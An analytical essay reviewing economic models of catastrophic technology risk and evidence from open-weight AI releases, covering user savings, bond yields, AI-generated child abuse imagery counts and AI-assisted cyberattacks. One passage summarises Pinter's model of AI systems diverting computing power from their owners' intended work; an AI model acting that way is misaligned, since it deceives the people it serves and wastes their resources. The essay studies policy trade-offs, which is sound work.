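In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asks whether faster science is still desirable if it helps people engineer new viruses sooner. An economist at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Clancy compares the world as it is with one where science stops for a year. The pause delays a year of discoveries, but it also delays by a year the start of what Clancy calls the time of perils, when engineered pandemics add *d* to everyone's yearly chance of dying.

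In a simplified version, a child is born on the day the danger begins and later has a child of their own. One extra year of danger brings a chance *d* of losing both lives, an expected loss of 2*d* lifetimes. New discoveries spread so slowly that only the grandchild benefits, whose lifetime is worth about 0.125% more because of higher income and 0.261% more because of better health. The expected loss equals the gain when 2*d* is 0.386%, so the break-even value of *d* is about 0.2% a year.

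The full model covers everyone, now and in the future. These are its main assumptions:

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before research benefits the average person | 74 years | 20 years from science to technology, then 54 for it to spread worldwide |
| Start of the danger | In 15 years | Forecasts |
| Yearly income growth from technology | 1%, or 0.75% for one year after a pause | Patents and surveys of research managers |
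| Share of gains in life expectancy due to science | 56% | Studies of child mortality, and judgement |
| Yearly chance that the world changes too much to forecast | 2% | Estimates for advanced AI, disasters and economic breaks |

The last assumption works like a discount rate, so a benefit 74 years away counts for 22% of its value. Clancy expresses the results as a multiple of the good done by giving the same amount of money to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

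| Added yearly risk of death | Return, simple health model | Return, realistic health model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 331 | 69 |
| 0.0021% (superforecasters) | 326 | 68 |
| 0.0385% (biosecurity experts) | 239 | 48 |
| Break-even risk | 0.155% | 0.13% |

In the simple model, a one-year pause slows population growth forever. Clancy prefers the realistic model, which keeps the number of births fixed and lets medical progress gradually slow down. It gives the headline return of roughly 70. An earlier version had a preferred return of 220 and a break-even risk of 0.2% to 0.5%, according to Clancy's summary, *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*. The return is therefore very sensitive to how an analyst models health, while the break-even risk is less so.

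A risk of 0.13% a year means about 10 million deaths a year, roughly as many as Covid-19 caused in 2021. The experts' forecast implies about 3 million deaths a year and the superforecasters' about 170,000. On either forecast, science does more good than harm if the possibility of extinction is excluded.

### Extinction and the value of the future

The forecasts come from a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) and experts debated each other before giving final answers. Clancy calculates that the experts' answers imply 18 times as much added yearly mortality as the superforecasters' answers, and 143 times the yearly extinction risk (1 in 4,375 compared with 1 in 625,000).

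Extinction would also end humanity's future, so the model must include a value for that future. Clancy measures it in years of present welfare, where one unit is a year of life for everyone alive today. In the realistic model, a year of science is worth about 0.03 units with the superforecasters' mortality figure and 0.02 with the experts'. Multiplying 0.03 by 625,000 gives a break-even value of about 19,000 years. If the future is worth more than that, a pause is better even on the superforecasters' figures. On the experts' figures, the break-even value is only 95 years.

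The value of the future depends on the discount rate. The table applies Clancy's formula for a future with a constant population and 1% yearly income growth.

| Yearly discount rate | Value of the future, in years of present welfare | Better choice, experts' risk | Better choice, superforecasters' risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62 | Continue | Continue |
| 1% | 150 | Pause | Continue |
| 0.2% | 1,750 | Pause | Continue |
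| 0.05% | 22,000 | Pause | Pause |

Some readers of Clancy's summary rejected constant discounting. They argued that at 1% a year, a civilisation 10,000 years away counts for practically nothing, so prehistoric people should have accepted its loss in return for a slightly better meal. Others replied that nobody 10,000 years ago could have known how their choices would affect us, and that discounting reflects this ignorance. That is a good reason to discount most distant effects, but not extinction, whose effect on human welfare in 10,000 years is easy to predict. One commenter suggested a rate that starts at 1% and falls over time, which would favour a pause more often. Another noted that if people settle other planets and the population grows a thousandfold, even 100 years of that future would exceed every threshold in the table.

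Clancy trusts the superforecasters more, for three reasons. Participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower risk estimates. People worried about AI also gave higher odds of asteroid strikes and other natural disasters, which suggests general pessimism. And in an older study, experts' central estimates implied 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, but there was apparently only one. This evidence is thin, and only 14 biosecurity experts took part in the tournament. Forecasters have since underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory.

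Clancy gives the experts a 1 in 4 chance of being right. Even if they are, Clancy sees a 50% chance that the danger no longer depends on new discoveries, and a 50% chance that faster science would shorten the dangerous period. That leaves about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. Clancy distrusts models that go so far beyond experience, and declines to turn this into an expected value. But 6% of 1 in 4,375 is about 1 in 70,000, and at that risk a pause is better if the future is worth more than roughly 2,100 years of present welfare. So someone who gives the distant future a lot of weight can't dismiss the experts just because they are probably wrong. This rough threshold ignores any chance that faster science reduces the risk of extinction, which would raise it.

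### When the danger can no longer be delayed

A pause would not reduce the danger if the dangerous discoveries are already public. In that case, Clancy's simple model gives a return of 330 using the superforecasters' figures and 305 using the experts'. The return falls as the danger grows, because fewer people survive to enjoy the benefits, but it stays positive unless everyone is certain to die, so no lower level of risk justifies a pause.

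This result does not apply directly to AI restrictions. In Clancy's example of acting too late, journals have already published the necessary biology, and progress in AI eventually lets attackers use it. Stopping the biology research would then be pointless, but restricting the AI model might still delay the danger. A developer can argue that restricting its model is too late only if attackers can already get an adequate substitute.

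### How much risk faster growth is worth

Clancy's model counts modest gains from ordinary science, while *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version 2024) considers AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. This Jones is Charles Jones of Stanford, not the Jones of Jones and Summers.

In the first of two models, each year of using the AI raises consumption by a rate *g* and carries a chance δ of extinction. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

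δ · v(c) < g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v(c) is roughly 6. If *g* is 10% and δ is 2%, the left side is 12% and people should stop at once. If δ is 1%, the left side is 6% and they should continue until v(c) reaches 10.

As people get richer, they value life more relative to extra consumption. How quickly this happens depends on risk aversion, the same number that drives the dismal theorem. With *c* as a multiple of today's consumption, Jones's formulas come to

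v(c) = 6 + ln c, if risk aversion is 1

v(c) = 7c − 1, if risk aversion is 2

In the first case, v(c) reaches 10 only when consumption is 55 times today's level, which takes 40 years of growth and carries a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. In the second, v(c) reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%, so people should stop after four and a half years, having taken a 4% risk of extinction. Estimates of the danger alone are therefore not enough to determine how long to continue.

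Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the start, after which the benefits last forever. In this model, AI can also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
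|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When risk aversion is 2 or more, even unlimited consumption justifies only a small risk, because well-being has an upper limit. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more. Jones discounts future life at 1% a year plus the death rate, so halving the 1% death rate lowers the combined rate from 2% to 1.5%. This raises the discounted length of life from 50 years to about 67, and a 25% chance of extinction would cancel that gain. The acceptable risks of 26.5% to 30% in the lower rows therefore come almost entirely from longer lives.

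Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With risk aversion of 2 and unlimited consumption, Jones's lower discount rate cuts it from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI lengthens them. The result for longer lives seems to contradict Clancy, in whose model a pause looks better when the future matters more. The results differ because Jones assumes people who reject the AI never get longer lives, while in Clancy's model a pause only delays the benefits by a year.

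It is usually better to assume that withholding a single capability delays its benefits. Suppose unlocking it brings Jones's halving of the death rate forward by one year. That would save 0.5% of the people alive, so even if they ignored future generations, they should accept at most about a 0.5% chance of extinction in return. Using Jones's cutoff of 25% or more would allow at least 50 times too much risk.

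Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, although many would consider extinction much worse. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer.

### Paying to reduce the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that developers will build the AI anyway and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. If *s* is the share of income spent, the best choice satisfies

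s / (1 − s) = ε · δ · V

where ε is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the remaining risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones first tries cautious values of 0.01 for ε, 1% for δ and 180 for V, which give 1.8%.

The full calculation assumes a one-time risk of 1% after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's national income would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, a country should spend 15.8% of its income every year for the decade. Across 10 million combinations of assumptions, the best share to spend averaged 8.1%, but in a third of them it was zero. That happens when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. For instance, lowering the initial risk from 1% to 0.1% makes it best to spend nothing. Jones chose the ranges for the assumptions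 without data on how well safety spending works, so the 8.1% mainly shows how much spending high values of life can justify.

These figures give no weight to future generations. Adding one generation as large as the current population raises the baseline from 15.8% to 29.5%. Unlike Clancy's result, the case for some spending does not depend on the value of the distant future.

A restriction reduces risk but also takes benefits away from users. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction is worth $100 to each person, or about $34 billion to the United States. A restriction that achieves this is worth keeping if the benefits Americans lose are worth less than $34 billion, unless another safeguard would provide the same protection at a lower cost.

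### Adopting a technology step by step

Unlike Jones's two models, the one in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) lets people learn about the danger as they go. The model considers a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Each sector of the economy decides when to switch to it, and if a disaster occurs, some sectors cannot switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely it is that one will ever happen.

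A sector should switch once the yearly gain exceeds

(chance that the disaster arrives this year) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (total loss if stuck)

Suppose switching to a new technology gains a sector $1 billion a year, but being unable to switch back when disaster strikes would cost it $100 billion. The technology has a 20% chance of being harmful, and if it is, the disaster arrives after five years on average, so the chance of a disaster this year is about 4%. If the chance of being unable to switch back is 10%, this year's expected loss is $400 million and the sector should switch now. If it is 50%, the expected loss is $2 billion and the sector should wait about four years, until the danger looks small enough. If switching back is impossible, it should wait nearly eight years. For an AI developer, the 10% case resembles offering a hosted model, and the irreversible case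 resembles publishing the weights.

The least dangerous sectors should therefore adopt the technology first, and adoption should usually speed up as confidence grows. More surprisingly, faster progress can justify slower adoption. Damage in this model grows with the technology's abilities. With a discount rate of 5% and growth of 3%, all future output is worth 50 times this year's. If growth is 4%, it is worth 100 times this year's, so a year's delay loses a smaller share of the total, while more is at stake in a disaster. This result depends on damage being large and rising in proportion to ability, which seems plausible for an AI model that helps attackers and researchers with the same tasks.

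Firms adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax set separately for each sector can correct this. If a government cannot set separate taxes, it can still improve welfare by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

Their model assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed regardless of how many people use the technology. This is doubtful for misuse, because if a capability stays locked for five years and no attacks occur, society still learns little about what attackers would do with it.

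### Liability or restrictions set in advance

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that people learn whether a technology is harmful only by using it. Scientists can improve either of two competing technologies, and each may be harmful. Suppose each improvement adds 10 units of benefit, and a harmful technology does a fixed 15 units of damage. After one improvement, a technology with a 50% chance of being harmful has an expected value of 10 − 7.5, or 2.5, so it is worth trying. If it proves harmful, people should stop using it, because its value is 10 − 15, or −5. But a second improvement would raise its value to 20 − 15, or 5, and make it worth using again.

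If the alternative is also fairly likely to be harmful (more than a 1 in 3 chance with these numbers), most scientists should work on improving the technology already known to do harm, a strategy Gans calls doubling down. A ban on research or use would prevent this, and a ban before first use would also prevent people from learning whether the technology was harmful.

Under liability, a developer pays for damage after it happens, which gives it a reason to consider possible damage beforehand. Gans finds that liability works better than advance restrictions in many cases. It works best when the harm is uncertain, further improvement could outweigh the harm, and the developer can pay. A developer could not pay for a catastrophe, just as no laboratory's insurance would cover a pandemic, and courts might not be able to trace an attack to the model. Liability therefore suits ordinary fraud or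 software damage better than pandemics, for which some advance restriction is easier to justify.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a compromise in which the regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a controlled trial. After a trial, the regulator either approves the system or withdraws it. They show that a tax on expected harm works less well when developers and regulators disagree about the risk and the regulator cannot observe what developers believe.

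*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, examines scenarios that combine growth with extinction risk. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) are about how fast to proceed, and the second covers the case where nobody knows how productive safety research will be.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies AI systems that divert computing power from the work their owners want. Diversion raises the chance of an economy-wide loss. Individual investors ignore this risk, so they may build too much AI capacity. In an example with two industries, however, a small charge on AI capacity in one industry raises human welfare overall, while a charge in the other lowers it. Restrictions on dangerous capabilities can similarly have side effects in markets the regulator was not considering, although Pinter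 models misbehaving AI rather than criminals.

### Applying the models to one capability

Clancy built the model for policies that cannot separate useful science from dangerous science, such as letting more skilled researchers immigrate. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Clancy said funders should still be selective where they can. An AI developer can often do this by unlocking help with protein design but not with making viruses more transmissible. The developer then needs to estimate how much sooner each capability would bring the benefits and the danger.

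In Clancy's model, a year of science brings both the benefits and the time of perils forward by a year. If a capability brought both forward by a day, benefits and costs would shrink together and the break-even risk would stay at about 0.13%. But if help with virology advanced science as a whole by one day and the time of perils by six months, the danger would move about 180 times as far as the benefits, and the break-even risk would fall to roughly 0.0008% a year. This is less than half the superforecasters' figure of 0.0021%, so unlocking would do net harm even on the optimistic forecast and without counting extinction. If the capability instead advanced science by a month and the danger by a day, unlocking would be worthwhile on either group's mortality forecast.

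Substitutes limit both movements. Attackers and laboratories wait different lengths of time for substitutes, so the models would need a separate arrival date for each group instead of one for the whole technology.

Most of these models leave out defensive use, so it needs a separate term. Clancy does test whether better science could make the time of perils less dangerous. With a 2% yearly chance that the world changes completely, that period lasts 50 years on average, so starting it a year early adds 2% to the total exposure. To compensate, science would have to cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2%, and Clancy estimates that a year of science cuts ordinary death rates by only 0.26%. By the same reasoning, a capability that brings the danger forward by six months would have to cut the later yearly risk by about 1%. A tool that greatly speeds up vaccine design or outbreak detection could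 achieve that, but a general research assistant might not.

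## What open-weight releases have shown so far

Developers have not made dangerous capabilities available to everyone, so analysts cannot check estimates of benefit and harm against experience. Open-weight releases are the closest precedent, because anyone can download the weights and the release cannot be undone. In February 2023, for example, Meta announced its language model Llama and offered the weights only to approved researchers and officials. Björkegren (2026) recounts in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that the weights leaked to the public on 3 March. Meta first tried to have the copies taken down, but in July it published Llama 2 for anyone to download.

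### Why releases are poor experiments

Developers choose which models to publish and when. In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open language model in about five years, two days before it released the stronger closed model GPT-5. OpenAI approved the open model partly because closed models were already ahead of it, according to *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers. Such a model adds little to what people could already get, so even if it does no harm, an analyst can't conclude that publishing the most capable model in the world would be safe. The Llama leak is better evidence in one respect, because Meta didn't choose the date, but it is only one case.

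The studies of engineered mice and gene data could compare restricted material with similar unrestricted material. An open model offers no such comparison, because everyone can download it on the same day. Closed models also keep improving after the release, so if online fraud rises by 20% over the next six months, the release might have caused all of the rise or none of it.

Harms are also hard to trace. A fraudulent email doesn't show which model wrote it. The provider of a hosted model can search its records for misuse, but nobody keeps such records for a model on a criminal's own computer. Benefits are hard to trace for the same reason, since a hospital that runs an open model privately may never report what it gained.

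### What users saved and what they could have saved

Prices and usage are easier to observe. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to hundreds of open and closed models and handles just under 1% of the market for such requests. They matched each model's daily usage and prices from May to September 2025 with its scores on standard tests.

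Closed models accounted for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. Competition explains much of the difference, because any company can host an open model. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, for example, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on graduate-level science questions. Nagle and Yue found that open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed ones, even after adjusting for price and test scores.

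They then calculated what users could have saved. For each closed model and each week from June to August, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored higher on a given test. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for instance, scored 75% on the science questions at $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% at $2.00. Whenever such an alternative existed, they assumed that all of the closed model's users switched to it. Total spending would then have fallen by 57% to 80%, with a median of 70.6%, depending on the test and on how they chose among suitable open models.

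To estimate savings for the whole market, they needed its size, which nobody publishes. They tried three methods.

| Basis for the estimate | Market in 2025 | Possible savings |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of technology leaders at 150 companies | $35.1 billion | $20.1 to $28.1 billion |
| Google's published token volumes | $42.7 billion | $24.5 to $34.2 billion |
| Estimates of OpenAI's revenue from developers | $60.4 billion | $34.7 to $48.3 billion |

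Nagle and Yue's preferred figure of $24.8 billion applies the median saving to the smallest market size, which still involves a large extrapolation. The survey put spending at $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025, and they assumed exponential growth for the rest of the year. If second-half spending had only matched the first half, the market would have been $17.2 billion and the possible savings about $12 billion.

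The $24.8 billion in savings went unrealised because users did not switch to open models. Nagle and Yue also estimated how much open models were already saving people, based on how much more users of those models would have paid for the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. They estimated these savings at only $350 million to $1.23 billion a year, about 1.4% to 5% of the unrealised savings.

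If users did switch, society would gain much less than the users saved. Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a year for a closed model that costs its developer $30,000 to run. The firm could instead pay a hosting company $13,000 a year for an open model that costs $12,000 to run. By switching, the firm saves $87,000, but the developer loses $70,000 in profit and the host gains $1,000. Society gains $18,000, which is the reduction in running costs. This calculation holds usage fixed, so it leaves out any further gains from people using AI for tasks that had been too expensive.

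The $24.8 billion leaves out the cost of switching, as Nagle acknowledges in an interview with Eastwood, *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* Companies build their own software around a particular closed model, and some have legal or security reasons to keep it. If the firm in the example spent $25,000 on switching, society would be worse off in the first year. Nagle thinks other reasons for staying are mistaken, such as the belief that private data becomes public when a company uses an open model. He is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, so he may be inclined to see the benefits of open models.

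Doing existing tasks more cheaply isn't innovation either. A laboratory that pays less to summarise papers has more money for experiments, but the estimate doesn't show whether it discovers anything. But the study also leaves out the benefits of models that people run on their own computers or adapt for special purposes, and of ideas that other developers take from published models. Nagle and Yue think these benefits could exceed the ones they measured.

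Most of the savings would also remain if developers restricted dangerous capabilities. A company that uses an open model for customer service would lose nothing if the developer had left virology out of the training data. The study is therefore evidence about the value of open models in general, but only weak evidence about the value of unlocking a dangerous capability.

### What people built with open models

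By August 2025, according to AI Frontiers, developers had shared more than 38,000 modified versions of models from the French company Mistral, 140,000 of Meta's Llama, and 160,000 of Qwen. These counts indicate a great deal of experimentation but don't measure its value, and many versions may be duplicates or abandoned experiments. If one version in 1,000 produced $1 million in benefits, the total would be about $338 million. If one in 100 did, it would be $3.4 billion.

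*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open models. It instead cites estimates for related activities, including one that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run. That comparison probably overstates the benefits of the largest open models, because they are much harder to run than ordinary software.

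People also use open models for reasons that price data don't capture. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models on their own machines. Members valued privacy, the freedom to experiment, and a model that its provider couldn't change or withdraw. Some wanted models that wouldn't refuse requests, which could help a legitimate researcher or a criminal. Members also complained that the software was hard to learn. They are enthusiasts, so their reasons may not be typical.

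The benefits to research are more specific. Lee and colleagues cite work in which researchers used open models to audit training data, make safety training more effective, and find weaknesses in safeguards. With the weights, researchers can examine a model's internal workings and test it with stronger attacks than a hosted service allows. Developers could provide part of this benefit by sharing weights privately with selected researchers. Open models have also helped defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used one to investigate its break-in, but nobody has totalled such cases.

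### What bond markets did

An analyst can look at how investors react to a release, including through interest rates, instead of adding up individual uses. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in the future, or don't expect to live that long, so borrowers must offer higher rates. Long-term rates should therefore rise when investors expect either rapid growth or a catastrophe.

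Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around AI releases, nearly all of them closed. Björkegren later repeated the analysis with 24 closed and 23 open releases between late 2022 and 2025, measuring yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. With both kinds combined, the effect was close to zero.

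The result suggests that investors may expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently, but it can't show which are better for welfare. Higher yields after open releases could reflect investors expecting faster growth, which is good, or greater danger, which is very bad. They could also reflect more firms borrowing to invest in AI because of open models.

The evidence is also fragile. For inflation-protected bonds, which are closer to what the theory describes, the rise after open releases was only 7 to 9 basis points and could be due to chance. Some of the other tests could not clearly separate the rise from the general trend in yields. With 47 releases in about three years and a window of 31 trading days around each, the average day falls within about two windows. Björkegren's method adjusts for this overlap, but it must assume that the effects of different releases add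 up, and that release dates are unrelated to other news that moves bond prices. The pattern did not depend consistently on how capable a model was or, among open models, on whether it came from China, which makes those explanations less likely, although 47 releases are too few to rule out much.

### Sexual abuse imagery

The most clearly documented harm from open models is sexual imagery of children. *Harm without limits* (2026), by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds such material online and works to have it removed, reports that its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. The analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos they saw.

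In October 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* reported that more of these images were found in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. Pandey, in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the figures as 6,310 and 4,512, which means 2.8 times as many images per month in 2026. The earlier figure of 8,029 also includes videos, so it isn't comparable with these.

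The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that these totals count what analysts found, which depends on where they looked and what the public reported. If analysts spent twice as long searching one forum, the count could rise even if nobody had made any more images. Much of the material stays on private computers or in encrypted messages, where analysts never see it, so the true number is almost certainly higher than the count. The growth rate is uncertain.

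Open image models have probably had a large marginal effect on the production of child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that they remain offenders' "tool of choice" because they run offline and nobody moderates what they produce. Members of some offender forums warn each other against hosted models, which could leave evidence, and some forums ban people who try to use them. A closed model is not an adequate substitute for these offenders. In December 2025, analysts found a single forum offering 202 adapted models, some made to reproduce the likeness of known victims.

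Offenders already have the older models, so another open-weight model of similar quality would add little harm, but one that was much more realistic or did something new could add a lot. The jump in videos came in a year when open video models became much more widely available, although analysts' searches may account for part of the increase.

These images do harm even when no camera recorded the scene, because many of them show identifiable children. In a 2017 Canadian survey that the foundation cites, nearly 70% of people whose childhood abuse had been recorded feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30% said this had happened. The survey predates AI imagery, but new images of the same people could prolong that fear.

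Children in the UK also report sexual images of themselves that they believe are fake. The Report Remove service received 420 such reports from under-18s in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that these include images altered without AI. The reports don't show whether an open model was involved. Neither they nor the foundation's counts cover images of adults.

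No one has put a monetary value on these harms, and even if someone had, it would be a mistake to subtract it from the savings on open language models. Nagle and Yue's estimates of those savings cover text but not image or video generation, and most of the harm comes from image and video models. A government could therefore restrict the release of those models without losing the savings on text.

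### Attackers with cheap models

Evidence on cyberattacks is more recent and less precise. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post about "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs let an AI model plan and carry out an attack, though their makers originally designed them to test an organisation's own defences. Martin (2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the attackers' low costs largely to these frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (the resellers sell access to hosted models).

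The NCSC added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also found the attacks easy to detect, though this could change if later tools are stealthier. But AI could still increase the damage by letting criminals use known techniques against more organisations. Suppose a criminal tries 1,000 organisations a year and breaks into the 20 (2%) that have left a well-known weakness open. If AI lets the criminal try 10,000, the number of break-ins rises to 200.

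The NCSC's report can't show how much of the rise is due to open weights, because some attackers used resold access instead. Suppose 60 of every 100 AI-assisted attacks use open models, and attackers would have carried out 45 of those with resold access if no open model had existed. Open models would then be responsible for 15 of the 100 attacks. The report doesn't estimate how many attacks used open models or how many of those would have happened without them.

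The rise in reported misuse also does not measure harm. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), published three weeks before the NCSC's post, described a surge in the discovery of software flaws. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting such flaws. AI-assisted attacks could still have risen if criminals were using AI for attacks they would have made anyway, or if reports were slow to arrive.

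An analyst has to distinguish between evidence of capability, use and harm. Tests on simulated networks show what a model can do, and the best open models have roughly kept pace with closed ones on these tests. The NCSC's report shows that attackers are using open models. Measuring the harm would require counting the losses and estimating how many would have occurred without open models, and nobody has published such a figure.

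### The argument over open release

People disagree about whether developers should keep their most capable open models behind the best closed ones. An AI Frontiers article argues against this, saying governments should allow open release by default and restrict it only when a model poses an unacceptable risk that they can't reduce in a less burdensome way. It warns that broader restrictions would leave users dependent on a few large companies whose models they can't inspect or adapt. Restricting models also isn't the only protection, because banks, social media platforms and suppliers of dangerous materials can block misuse.

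The commentary cites the counts of modified models as evidence of the benefits. On risk, it relies mainly on the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which found that experts disagreed about several dangers and that AI's effect on cyberattacks was unclear. The commentary also judged that the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages. That judgement may have been reasonable in August 2025, but it is hard to maintain for cybercrime given the NCSC's later description of faster, cheaper and more persistent attacks.

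The commentary also argues that regulators should give less weight to a risk when they have little confidence in the estimate. This can count uncertainty twice. If a release is equally likely to add nothing or 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic, the expected increase is 0.1 points, which already accounts for the chance that it adds no risk. Reducing that figure to 0.02 because the evidence is weak is equivalent to lowering the probability of the bad case from 50% to 10%. Claims about benefits should also require evidence, and the number of modified models is weak evidence of their value. The commentary's argument is more persuasive against restrictions that have obvious downsides and might not work.

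Özcan and colleagues argue instead for tiered release, in which a developer makes a model more open only after showing that the risks are manageable. Their main evidence is that users can remove an open model's safeguards at little cost and, according to a study they cite, that even well-meaning users can weaken them by accident when adapting a model. Licence terms may not help much, since users in China allegedly put Meta's models to military uses that the licence prohibited. Developers also follow different standards, so one company may publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

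Any single developer has less reason to hold back because attackers could use a rival's model instead. Tiered release therefore works much better if most leading developers adopt it. Demonstrating safety is also difficult when the main concern is an event too rare for tests to measure its probability. A strict safety standard could keep every capable model closed, while a lenient one might have little effect.

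The commentary in AI Frontiers agrees that open models are easier to misuse and harder to withdraw, and it would accept independent testing before release. The two sides mainly disagree about what to do when the tests leave the risk uncertain. That depends partly on the cost of waiting, which can be roughly estimated from Nagle and Yue's figures. If developers delayed new open models by six months, users would lose at most half of the $1.23 billion in realised yearly savings, or $615 million at 2025 volumes, and less if they kept using older models. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would cost $1 trillion at $10 million per life, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such an epidemic by about 0.06 percentage points. If research, privacy and other unmeasured benefits were worth nine times as much as the savings, the delay would need to reduce the chance by about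 0.6 points.

### What the absence of a catastrophe can show

No open-weight model is known to have caused a catastrophe. This is evidence of safety, but only very weak evidence about rare disasters. Özcan and colleagues went further in 2025, warning that the absence of a catastrophe "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety".

If catastrophes happen at a constant average rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3/*n*. After *n* years without a catastrophe, the yearly rate could therefore still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For example, after 30 years without one, the rate could still be one per decade.

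The record for capable open models is much shorter. The table shows how the limit depends on which model an analyst starts from.

| Start of the record | Years to December 2026 | Highest yearly rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of Llama, March 2023 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Release of DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Release of Kimi K3's weights, July 2026 | 0.4 | 8 |

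Even the longest of these records can't rule out a rate of four catastrophes every five years, but the disagreements that matter for policy are about rates near 1% a year or lower. Ruling out the 1.5% yearly risk of an epidemic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study would take 200 years without such an epidemic.

By the same calculation, a few years without an epidemic should change estimates of the yearly risk very little. If the risk is 1.5% a year, the chance of no epidemic in 3.8 years is about 94%. If it is 0.3%, the chance is about 99%. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 51%.

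The record is more useful as evidence against extreme predictions. If open models had brought a 90% chance of catastrophe every year since March 2023, the chance of seeing no catastrophe by now would have been about 2 in 10,000. The record is also informative about events that would happen often if open models made them easy. Several years without a rise in a common kind of attack would be good evidence that open models had not greatly increased it, provided that someone had tracked the number of attacks.

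Counting each model separately doesn't tighten the limit on the yearly rate of catastrophes. If a thousand open models had each been available for 3.8 years without a catastrophe, the rule of three would limit the yearly rate to about 0.08% per model, but the limit for all thousand models together would still be about 0.8 catastrophes a year.

The rule also assumes a constant rate, which is unlikely here. Models from 2023 lacked many of the capabilities of 2026 models, so the early years are weak evidence about the current danger. Attackers may also need months or years to turn a new capability into a successful attack, and investigators might never learn which model they used. The limits in the table are therefore too low if the danger has grown since the record began, or if a catastrophe already in motion is not yet visible.

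## Partial and staged unlocking

A developer that cannot rule out a catastrophe has options between refusing everyone access and publishing the model's weights. It can host the model on its own servers, limit access to vetted users, give defenders access first, test the capability with a small group, or leave one dangerous subject out of the training data. Each option changes a different part of the welfare estimate.

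| Design | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Hosting the capability instead of publishing weights | The cost of losing the power to reverse the decision |
| Access for verified users | The number of attackers who gain the capability |
| A head start for defenders | The damage attackers can do once they catch up |
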